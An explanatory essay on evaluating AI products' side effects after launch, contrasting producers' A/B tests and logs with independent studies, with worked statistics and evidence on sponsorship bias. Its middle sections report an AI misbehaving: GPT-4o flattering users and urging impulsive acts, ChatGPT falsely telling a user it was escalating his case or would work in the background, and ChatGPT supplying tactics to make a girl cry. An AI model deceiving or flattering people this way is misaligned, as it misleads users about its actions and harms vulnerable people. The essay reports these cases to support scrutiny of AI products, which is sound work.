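# Independent evaluation of AI side effects after launch, and how it differs from producers' own evidence

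## What does it mean to evaluate an AI product's side effects?

Evaluating an AI product's side effects means finding out how using it affects people, beyond the job its maker sells it to do. The subject draws on computer science, which has mostly studied what AI systems can do, and on fields such as drug safety, road safety and programme evaluation (the study of whether public programmes work), which have long studied what happens to people once something is in use. AI companies collect a great deal of evidence about their products, mainly to build, ship and improve them. Finding out how a year of use affects a person takes different comparisons and usually different data.

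### The basic terms

A *side effect* is any effect of using a product, on the user or on anyone else, other than the purpose for which the company offers it. Some side effects are good, but people worry mostly about the harmful ones. A chatbot sold as a writing assistant may become a lonely user's main source of companionship. Software that flags tumours on scans may, over the years, make radiologists worse at spotting tumours without it. A driverless taxi may deliver its passenger safely but hold up an ambulance on the way. Professional evaluators also define effects broadly. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results Based Management* (2002) defines an effect as an "intended or unintended change" that an intervention causes directly or indirectly.

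The *producer* is the company that develops or sells the product, such as the chatbot firm, the maker of the scan software, or the company behind the taxis. A hospital that buys the scan software is not its producer, though it may also be reluctant to learn that the purchase was a mistake.

An *independent party* is an evaluator whose selection, pay, access and right to publish do not depend on the producer's approval of the result. A university team with a public grant could be the independent party for the chatbot, a national health institute for the scan software, and a government crash investigator for the taxi. The OECD glossary defines external evaluation as evaluation by people outside the responsible organisations. It defines independent evaluation separately, requiring freedom from those organisations' control, full access to information and full autonomy in reporting. A consultancy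 that the chatbot firm hires, briefs and can silence is external but not independent. Picciotto's *The Logic of Evaluation Independence and Its Relevance to International Financial Institutions* makes it a critical point that evaluators do not report to the people in charge of what they evaluate.

*Independent data* are data whose collection, definitions and release the producer does not control. Examples are chat logs that users give to researchers, a hospital's patient records, and police collision reports. Control over definitions matters because a taxi company that decides which bumps count as collisions can influence its crash rate even if every record is accurate.

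Side effects are defined by reference to a purpose, but an evaluator who starts from the producer's purpose will tend to measure what the producer had in mind. Michael Scriven, a philosopher and a founder of evaluation as a discipline, noticed that the testers at the American magazine *Consumer Reports* tested products against their own standards and never asked manufacturers what they were trying to achieve. In 1972 he proposed that evaluators of social programmes do the same, and called the method goal-free evaluation. Scriven wanted evaluators not to know the goals, but Youker (2024), in *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation*, points out that the magazine's testers merely ignored them. Ignoring the goals is the practical option for AI products, because everybody has seen the advertising. The evaluator measures sleep, school marks or debts whether or not the producer mentioned them, and sorts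 purposes from side effects later.

### Two questions about one chatbot

Take an invented chatbot, Wren, which a company offers for everyday advice. The company has built a new version, B, and wants to know whether it pleases current users more than the existing version, A. It runs an A/B test: it gives each version to randomly chosen users for a month and asks them for ratings. The result is a difference between two averages:

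$$D_{\text{production}} = \bar{S}_B - \bar{S}_A$$

Here $\bar{S}_B$ is the average satisfaction score among users who had version B, and $\bar{S}_A$ is the average among users who had version A. If $D_{\text{production}}$ is above zero by more than chance would explain, the company ships B.

An evaluator wants to know whether people are better or worse off after a year than they would have been without Wren. That is also a difference between averages:

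$$D_{\text{evaluation}} = \bar{W}_1 - \bar{W}_0$$

$\bar{W}_1$ is the average well-being, after twelve months, of a defined group of people who had access to Wren. $\bar{W}_0$ is the average well-being the same people would have had on the same date without access. Evaluators call $\bar{W}_0$ the *counterfactual*. They cannot observe it, because everyone in the group had access, so they have to estimate it, usually from a comparison group that did not have the product.

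Suppose that average well-being on a 100-point scale would be 70 without Wren, 66 with version A and 67 with version B. Switching from A to B raises users' well-being by one point but still leaves them three points worse off than if Wren did not exist. The company's test would not detect this three-point loss, even if it measured well-being instead of satisfaction and ran for a full year, because everyone in the test has some version of Wren. Detecting the loss requires a comparison group without Wren.

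| | The producer's test | The evaluator's study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do users like version B more than version A? | Are people better or worse off for having Wren? |
| Comparison | One version against another | Wren against no Wren, or against a realistic alternative |
| Outcome | Satisfaction | Well-being, including changes nobody intended |
| Population | Current users | Everyone who started, including those who quit, and other people the product affects |
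| Time span | One month | One year |
| Cost of a mistake | The company ships the weaker version and can reverse the decision next month | Harm continues unnoticed, or people lose a product that was helping them |

The population row is easy to overlook. Someone who was in distress when they stopped using Wren last spring is not a current user, so they have no satisfaction score.

Satisfaction can also mislead about the people who stay. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had done well in user tests. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a generative-AI assistant for staff handling benefit claims in Colorado. The staff gave it good reviews, and results improved on the historical baseline, but the assistant saved no time compared with a control group. From the reviews and the before-and-after figures alone, the agency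 would have credited the software with a gain that the trial did not find. The trial also hinted at a benefit outside its main hypothesis, as different reviewers may have become more consistent with one another. Ho and colleagues call user satisfaction a necessary but insufficient ground for buying a tool.

Producers use evidence to decide how to build, change and release a product, which one can call *evidence-based production*, while evaluators use it to judge what a product in use has done to people, which one can call *evidence-based evaluation*. Neither term is settled. The closest established terms are *formative* and *summative* evaluation, which Scriven introduced in 1967. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) repeats a well-known analogy in which the cook tasting the soup is formative evaluation and the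 guests tasting it is summative. In Scriven's scheme, summative evaluation begins once the developers have made their last revisions and released the product.

The same article warns against treating the two as different kinds of study. They differ in purpose, and one set of results can serve both. Wren's company could run the year-long comparison itself. Outsiders also often work for production. At the most demanding level of formative evaluation on Scriven's list, external experts run systematic experiments with end users before release. Formative evaluation can also be rigorous. Scriven thought careless midcourse corrections would send a project in the wrong direction, and a large A/B test, because it assigns users at random, is often a cleaner experiment than anything an outside evaluator can arrange.

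Evaluators have long disagreed about which of the two deserves more effort. The psychologist Lee Cronbach, writing about school courses in the 1960s, held that evaluation does more good while a course "is still fluid" than when it appraises a product already on the market. He had a point, since a flaw that the developers fix before release hurts nobody. Scriven answered from the buyer's side, asking who would want their children to learn reading by a method half as effective as another at the same price. A parent choosing between such methods needs a verdict on them. The disagreement matters somewhat less for AI products, because producers keep changing them after launch and a verdict can still improve the next version. These changes also make the evaluator's job harder, since the Wren that people used in January may be gone by June.

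### Who does the analysis and who controls the data

The term "independent evaluation" covers at least two properties, and a study can have one without the other.

| | Producer controls the data | Producer does not control the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Producer does the analysis** | A chatbot company compares two versions using its own logs | A driverless-car company compares its cars with human drivers using police collision records |
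| **Independent party does the analysis** | University researchers study chat logs that the company selected and supplied | A health institute compares patients in hospitals with and without the scan software, using the hospitals' own records |

Readers are most likely to be misled by the study in the lower-left cell, because the researchers work at a university. Even honest and skilled researchers cannot find what is missing from the data they are given. If the company supplies conversations only from accounts that were active last month, the data exclude everyone who had already quit. In the upper-right cell, the car company's analyst has an obvious interest in the answer, but rivals and critics can obtain the same police records and repeat the calculations. It is far from clear that the university's study deserves more trust than the car company's.

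A real study can also fall under more than one column. For example, calculating a crash rate requires both collision reports, which the police may hold, and the number of miles driven, which the company may hold.

A producer can restrict the collection of data about an AI product before a customer starts using it. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent American law school that was about to license a new generative-AI platform when it found a clause in the contract forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The school had experts in AI governance on its faculty and a standing committee on AI, and it would have had plenty of users to study, but the clause would have barred it from doing so. Last-minute negotiation removed the restriction, which suggests that other customers might also get such clauses removed if they notice them.

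### Why testing before launch cannot do the whole job

Before release, producers rely largely on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, and on *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke the system into bad behaviour. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare most of this work to a clinical trial, and say the missing part resembles epidemiology and the monitoring of drugs already on sale. They are promoting their own sponsored evaluation forum, so they have a reason to find a gap. But in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) also hold that monitoring after launch must accompany testing before it. Their co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic.

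Tests before launch can miss side effects partly because the participants are never quite the same as the people who later use the product. There are also too few of them to reveal rare harms, since a harm that affects one user in fifty thousand will probably not occur among a few thousand testers. Drug regulators know this problem well. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Reports to an American database of adverse events helped to identify it, and the authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

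People also use products in ways nobody planned. Doctors prescribe drugs for conditions outside the approved label, and side effects turn up that no trial looked for. This problem is harder with generative AI because producers deliberately build it for open-ended use, with hardly any equivalent of an approved label. For example, Wren's company tested its product on recipes and travel plans, but some users will ask it whether to leave their husbands.

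Other effects develop slowly. Schwartz and Waters observe that over-reliance on a chatbot builds up over thousands of everyday interactions. A company cannot observe a year's habit in a month, and few companies will hold a product back for a year to find out. Benchmarks measure a system's immediate outputs, which *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls first-order effects. The paper separates these from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using the system, and third-order effects, the broader changes in society.

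Finally, some of the people a product affects never use it, such as the cyclist beside a driverless taxi. Effects on these people may depend on how many others have adopted the product, in which case a trial with a few hundred users could not produce them. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) calls tests of capability "critical, but insufficient" and uses misinformation as an example. A test of the model can show how readily it produces falsehoods, but whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and whether the application marks the text as synthetic. Whether public trust suffers depends on factors such as the state of fact-checking.

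In medicine, a benchmark can establish that a diagnostic model is accurate, but not that installing it reduces misdiagnosis, which also depends on whether the model fits the clinic's routine and whether physicians follow its advice. Ho and colleagues sort seven evaluation methods by whether they can measure a causal effect and how long a period they cover. Only pilots and randomised trials can measure a causal effect, and they cover a medium period. Audits, quality assurance and routine performance measurement cover longer periods but can't measure causal effects, at least in their ordinary form. The question about Wren concerns a causal effect over a year, so neither group suits it. One remedy the article mentions is to combine routine quality checks with a random set of cases handled without the AI, so that there is always a comparison group.

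Testing before launch is still necessary. It catches hazards while they are easy to fix and before anyone is hurt. Findings from monitoring can also improve this testing. For example, reports that medical devices worked less well for some racial groups led American regulators to revise their guidance on who should take part in trials.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that developers' testing and outside evaluation complement each other. The team gathered 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by third parties. They scored each from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of the gap comes from the method, since the team found outside studies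 by searching for work on these topics, while a developer's report scored zero on any topic it omitted. The scores also measure detail rather than soundness, and they concern models before deployment, not their later effects on people.

Only developers can report with authority where their training data came from, what their computing costs, or how they treat the workers who label data and moderate content. About 8 per cent of the developers' reports touched on those workers, and third parties added almost nothing. One commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that social-impact evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Independent evaluators therefore depend on companies for some facts that the companies have little reason to volunteer.

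## What can a producer's own evidence show?

A chatbot company has more evidence about its product than anyone else, and it gathers most of that evidence to decide whether a new version should replace the old one. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that it had to withdraw within days, which led it to explain in some detail how it makes this decision.

### From a candidate to a release

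OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's training process as of that spring. Engineers train a candidate model partly by scoring its answers, which makes similar answers more likely when the score is high. The scores, which engineers call *reward signals*, reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

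OpenAI then runs *offline evaluations*, which test the model on sets of prompts without involving users. They measure mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Separate safety evaluations can block a launch. In April 2025 these concentrated on harm by malicious users, but also covered the model's answers to questions about subjects such as suicide. OpenAI tested for invented facts and deception too, but mostly to track progress, so a bad score would not by itself have stopped a release.

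Experienced employees also spend a good deal of time talking to each candidate model. In these sessions, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", testers judge whether the model seems helpful and respectful. If the candidate still looks promising, the company gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. After launch, it watches feedback and usage across all users, and it can search their conversations.

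All of these steps measure the model's answers or people's reactions to those answers while they are using the model. An employee might guess during a vibe check that a certain tone would be bad for a lonely person, but nobody at this stage finds out whether that guess is right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) describes how the company chose the update, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates, kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. The company chose a version that staff called HH. Users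 preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The offline evaluations looked good too, but some human testers told the company that the model felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific these doubts were. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

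OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and an unease that nobody had measured, and it relied on the numbers. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, though its researchers were studying related problems and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined badly. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, and together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings had therefore helped to train the model and then to judge it. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more, and the flattery will score as an improvement in a test based on their ratings. The A/B test was a sound measure of which version users liked, and a larger one would only have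 made the company more confident.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained publicly almost at once. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two explanations, gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million.

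The previous version, which staff called GG, also had this fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. Like Wren's A/B test, a comparison of HH with GG could not reveal a harm that both versions caused.

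In its first explanation, OpenAI admitted relying too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its second, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, take the vibe checks more seriously, and try some versions on volunteers first. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good, a rule that would probably have stopped HH. OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. But it would still be measuring satisfaction, and none of the promised changes involved following people's lives outside the chat.

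### Counting users in distress

When the April update was released, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress. Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of such distress. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so an estimate of 0.07 per cent means about 560,000 people.

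| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show signs of more than one problem, so the total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people. That total covers only one week. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total for that group would be 560,000, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million. The published shares are not enough to determine where the yearly total falls between those two figures.

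To produce the estimates, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what counts as a sign of each problem, and asked outside clinicians to review its definitions. A team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations, using an automated system to flag those that seemed to fit. Such a system, or *classifier*, makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some people who show the signs and flags others who do not. Let $p$ be the true share of users who show the signs, $r$ the share of those users whom the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of everyone else whom it flags wrongly. The share of users it flags is then

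$$q = rp + f(1-p)$$

When $p$ is tiny, the second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose the raw flagged share is 0.07 per cent and the classifier catches 80 per cent of real cases. The true number of people is about 500,000 if the classifier wrongly flags 2 in every 10,000 other users, but about 100,000 if it wrongly flags 6 in 10,000. The raw share can also be too low. If the classifier raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true number would be about 1.1 million.

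OpenAI acknowledged this problem, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, and said it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. But it gave neither $r$ nor $f$ in its announcement, and did not explain whether it had corrected the estimates for them. Outsiders had no sample of conversations on which to measure the errors themselves. They also could not tell how many flagged users were actually ill, or whether the shares had been higher in the spring, when the more sycophantic versions were in use. OpenAI might be able to measure the spring shares by running the same classifiers over conversations from that period, if it still has them.

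Even exact counts would not show how many people ChatGPT had made worse. The technology newsletter Platformer compared the figures with American survey data, in which 12.6 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. Mental health professionals, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the danger, because 5 to 15 per cent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Both comparisons are limited, because the first compares survey answers covering a year with chats from a single week, and the second concerns people who might be vulnerable, most of whom may never have shown any sign of it to a chatbot.

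OpenAI also reported that undesired answers in these areas, by its own definitions, had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent in real use. Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 answers found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That is decent evidence that the answers improved, although the clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI had assembled and agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The automated scores deserve more caution. On mental health conversations, compliance with the desired behaviour rose from 27 per cent to 92 per cent between two versions of GPT-5. But OpenAI explained in an addendum to GPT-5's system card (its published safety report) that it had built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that existing models were getting wrong. A new model will tend to outscore an old one on questions chosen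 because the old one failed them, even if it is no better overall.

OpenAI has not updated the weekly shares in its newer announcements. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October shares still held, 630,000 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would fall into each of the other groups. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50 per cent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave no starting figure, so the rise could have been from 20 safe responses in 100 to 30, or from 60 to 90.

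### The people who read the chats

Software does most of the searching, but people read some of the conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies. Part of their job was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details, though it admits that some get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. This work is a pure example of evidence-based production, because the contractors judge the reply and their job does not include finding out what happened to the person who received it.

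Other reviewers look for signs of danger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a procedure in which automated systems flag an account or a conversation for trained staff to read in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible threat to others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the few employees who searched through millions of messages for disturbing material could not keep up with it.

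Safety flags are of little use unless somebody acts on them. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), by a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot persuaded over nearly a month that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages to him. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report the episode to the company, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review.

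### Where the producer has the advantage

The company's records can contain things a person has told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A researcher with her therapist's notes and her family's full cooperation would have missed these thoughts.

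The volume of these records also lets a company find faults that nobody thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, described how OpenAI uses AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and the code deleted all the user's data. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly said it would work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. The judges reviewed millions of conversations in several languages, far more than any outside team is likely to obtain.

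The method can miss flattery, since a flattered user's mood may improve. OpenAI's logs are also incomplete evidence, because the judges read only conversations from users whose settings allow it. OpenAI also plans to encrypt messages so that even the company would be unable to read them, except in cases of the most serious risk.

Random assignment may be the producer's most valuable advantage. An outsider who compares heavy and light users of a chatbot can't be sure the two groups were alike to begin with. In an A/B test, the company assigns users to versions at random, so the groups are alike on average and a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. Large tests can detect even rare harms. Suppose that in one week 70 of 100,000 users of the old version showed signs of psychosis, and 140 of 100,000 users of the new one did. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation.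 With 5,000 users on each version, the expected counts would be about 4 and 7, and the company would learn almost nothing. OpenAI could have run a test like the larger one in April 2025 if it had been counting those signs.

A company can also act on what it finds. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions two days after completing the launch. An outside evaluator could hardly have designed a study in that time, and would have had no power to change the product.

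### What the company's data leave out

OpenAI's weekly percentages, like Wren's satisfaction scores, leave out everyone who has stopped using the product. In the logs, an unused account looks the same whether its owner recovered, moved to a rival product or died. Chat logs also don't record hospital admissions or deaths unless somebody types them in. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died.

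Effects on people who never use the product are even harder to see. In one conversation in Sheahan, a user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT supplied increasingly forceful tactics. The AI judge picked out the conversation because the user became anxious about getting a reply from her. If the tactics had worked and delighted the user, the method might have missed the conversation. In either case, the log would not show what happened to the girl.

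Another reason that effects taking a year to develop are difficult to measure is that the model changes in the meantime. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, so a regular user used several versions, and an A/B test between two of them covers only part of that user's experience. The company also has no logs of the lives of people without ChatGPT, whom it would need as a comparison group.

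The company also decides what to count. It began with psychosis and mania, and treated depression mainly through its work on suicide and self-harm. It had reasons for this choice, and the clinicians it consulted agreed, but a user whose mood sinks slowly over months without any mention of suicide may appear in none of the three rows. OpenAI also decides what counts as emotional reliance rather than healthy engagement, although reliance can raise the figures that its business depends on. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Users who cannot stop using it also return. In October 2025, the month in which OpenAI published its estimates, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per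 cent by the end of the year.

A company can fill some of these gaps by studying its users outside the logs, as OpenAI did with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in a study of emotional use. The study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. According to the New York Times article excerpted on the MIT Media Lab website, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI took up the idea months later, after reports that some users had been badly affected.

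## Does it matter who pays for a study and controls it?

Medicine has the best measurements of how a sponsor affects research, because researchers have long compared trials funded by manufacturers with trials funded by others. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI products. Studies of social media and of one hospital algorithm are the nearest substitutes.

### The evidence from drugs and devices

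The standard source is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues. It covers 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. The main results are *risk ratios*:

$$RR = \frac{\text{share of industry studies with some feature}}{\text{share of other studies with that feature}}$$

Sponsored studies are 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to report favourable results on efficacy (whether the treatment works). If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

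| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Harm results favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

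Sponsorship bias is well established for benefits but largely unmeasured for harms, which matter most for side effects. The row on harms has the weakest evidence in the table. Its confidence interval is compatible with sponsored studies reporting reassuring harm results anywhere from a third less often than other studies to almost three times as often. Lundh and colleagues call the harm results similar, but they rate this evidence as very low in quality.

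Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who received which treatment. These checks do not cover everything that can skew a result, though. For example, a company can run a trial flawlessly but compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's.

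Companies pay for trials of drugs they have reason to believe in, so their trials might succeed more often even without bias. That could also explain part of the gap, but it can't easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with the studies' own results.

Later evidence is consistent with this. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena and colleagues (2023) examined 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those it funded jointly with others. Heavily cited trials are probably successful ones, so neither figure describes trials in general.

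### How a company can shape research without fraud

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can shape what scientists learn about their products, almost entirely by means that don't require anyone to falsify data.

A company can withhold what its own research finds. Its scientists generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company hid research on risks to children, including children using its virtual-reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been made to protect minors' privacy.

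A company can also publish selectively. Facebook employees published a paper showing that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on an intervention that failed or backfired, although some presumably did. A company that tests twenty useless interventions at the usual 5 per cent threshold can expect about one to show a statistically significant effect by luck.

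Design choices that skew results are harder to spot. When Twitter (now X) tested whether users' fact-checking notes reduced the spread of false posts, it measured sharing only after a note had appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the notes looked more useful than they were.

Funding can shape a field even if it never changes a researcher's mind. A company can fund scientists whose methods already tend to produce results that suit it, without interfering in their work. Those scientists then publish more and win promotion, and their methods spread. Philosophers of science call this *industrial selection*. Makers of drugs for irregular heartbeats did this with scientists whose methods tended to find the drugs safe and effective. This is a problem for disclosure rules, because each scientist can truthfully say that the sponsor never interfered.

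Access to data works in much the same way. In a collaboration with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, Meta agreed to give four selected laboratories data about teenage users. The laboratories are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw, so they cannot study the effects of "eating disorder adjacent" material. Meta had found in its own research that such material made up 10.5 per cent of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, against 3.3 per cent for other teenagers.

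The 2025 paper argues from chosen examples, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Some of the same researchers then tried to measure industry ties directly in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). They examined 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period that each journal's disclosure rules cover. They found such ties in 49 per cent of the articles, but only 20 per cent mentioned one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie.

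The ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms themselves behave. That fits the theory that industry money draws attention towards users and away from products, though companies may simply support people who were already interested in users. The measure is also broad, since one author's old grant is enough to count a whole article as tied. The study did not test whether the tied articles reached different findings from the others, a comparison that Lundh and colleagues made for drugs.

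### One result under three thresholds

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' most precise example of a design choice comes from an experiment on Facebook before the 2020 American presidential election, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024). A joint team of academics and Meta employees recruited 19,857 Facebook users. They paid a random 27 per cent of the users $150 to stay off Facebook for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week.

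The team scored each person's reported vote as 1 for Donald Trump, −1 for Joe Biden and 0 for anything else. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026 (95 per cent interval 0.005 to 0.046). That drop could occur if 1.3 per cent of Trump voters switched to Biden, or if 2.6 per cent of them did not vote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the result as a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Trump, which fits only the second case.

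The raw *p-value* was 0.015. If leaving Facebook had no effect, a difference this large would turn up by luck in about 1.5 per cent of such experiments. But the team was testing eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, or sixteen in all. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 would be

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

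To allow for this, the team converted its p-values into *q-values*. A q-value is roughly the share of false alarms to expect among results at least as strong as the one in question. The vote result had a q-value of 0.076, above the 0.05 threshold the team had set in advance.

| Threshold | Where Meta's researchers used it | Would the vote result pass? |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.10 | A 2010 study of Facebook's benefits for well-being | Yes |
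| p below 0.05 | A 2012 study of Facebook's benefits for voter turnout | Yes |
| q below 0.05 | The 2020 election experiment | No |

Facebook's effect on how people voted was not statistically significant under the rule used in the election experiment, but it would have counted as an effect under the rules the company's researchers had used to assess benefits.

This shows how much a threshold can affect a conclusion, but it is weak evidence that Meta chose this threshold to hide a harm. Allcott and colleagues applied the same rule to every outcome, good or bad, and the academics had the final say on the analysis plan. Their summary also lists the possible effect on votes among its four main findings. The two studies of benefits were about a decade older and came from other teams. Still, a strict threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real effects, and the company benefits when a missed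 effect is a harm. Readers can guard against this by checking the interval, which here excludes zero under any of the three rules.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

A second experiment in the same project had a more serious problem. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook users a feed in reverse chronological order and compared them with users who kept the normal algorithmic feed. The algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less content from untrustworthy sources, which made the algorithm seem to protect users from such content.

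The academics had a good deal of formal independence. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor findings. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) adds that the company did not pay the academics. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission", and that the two academic leaders already had ties to Meta.

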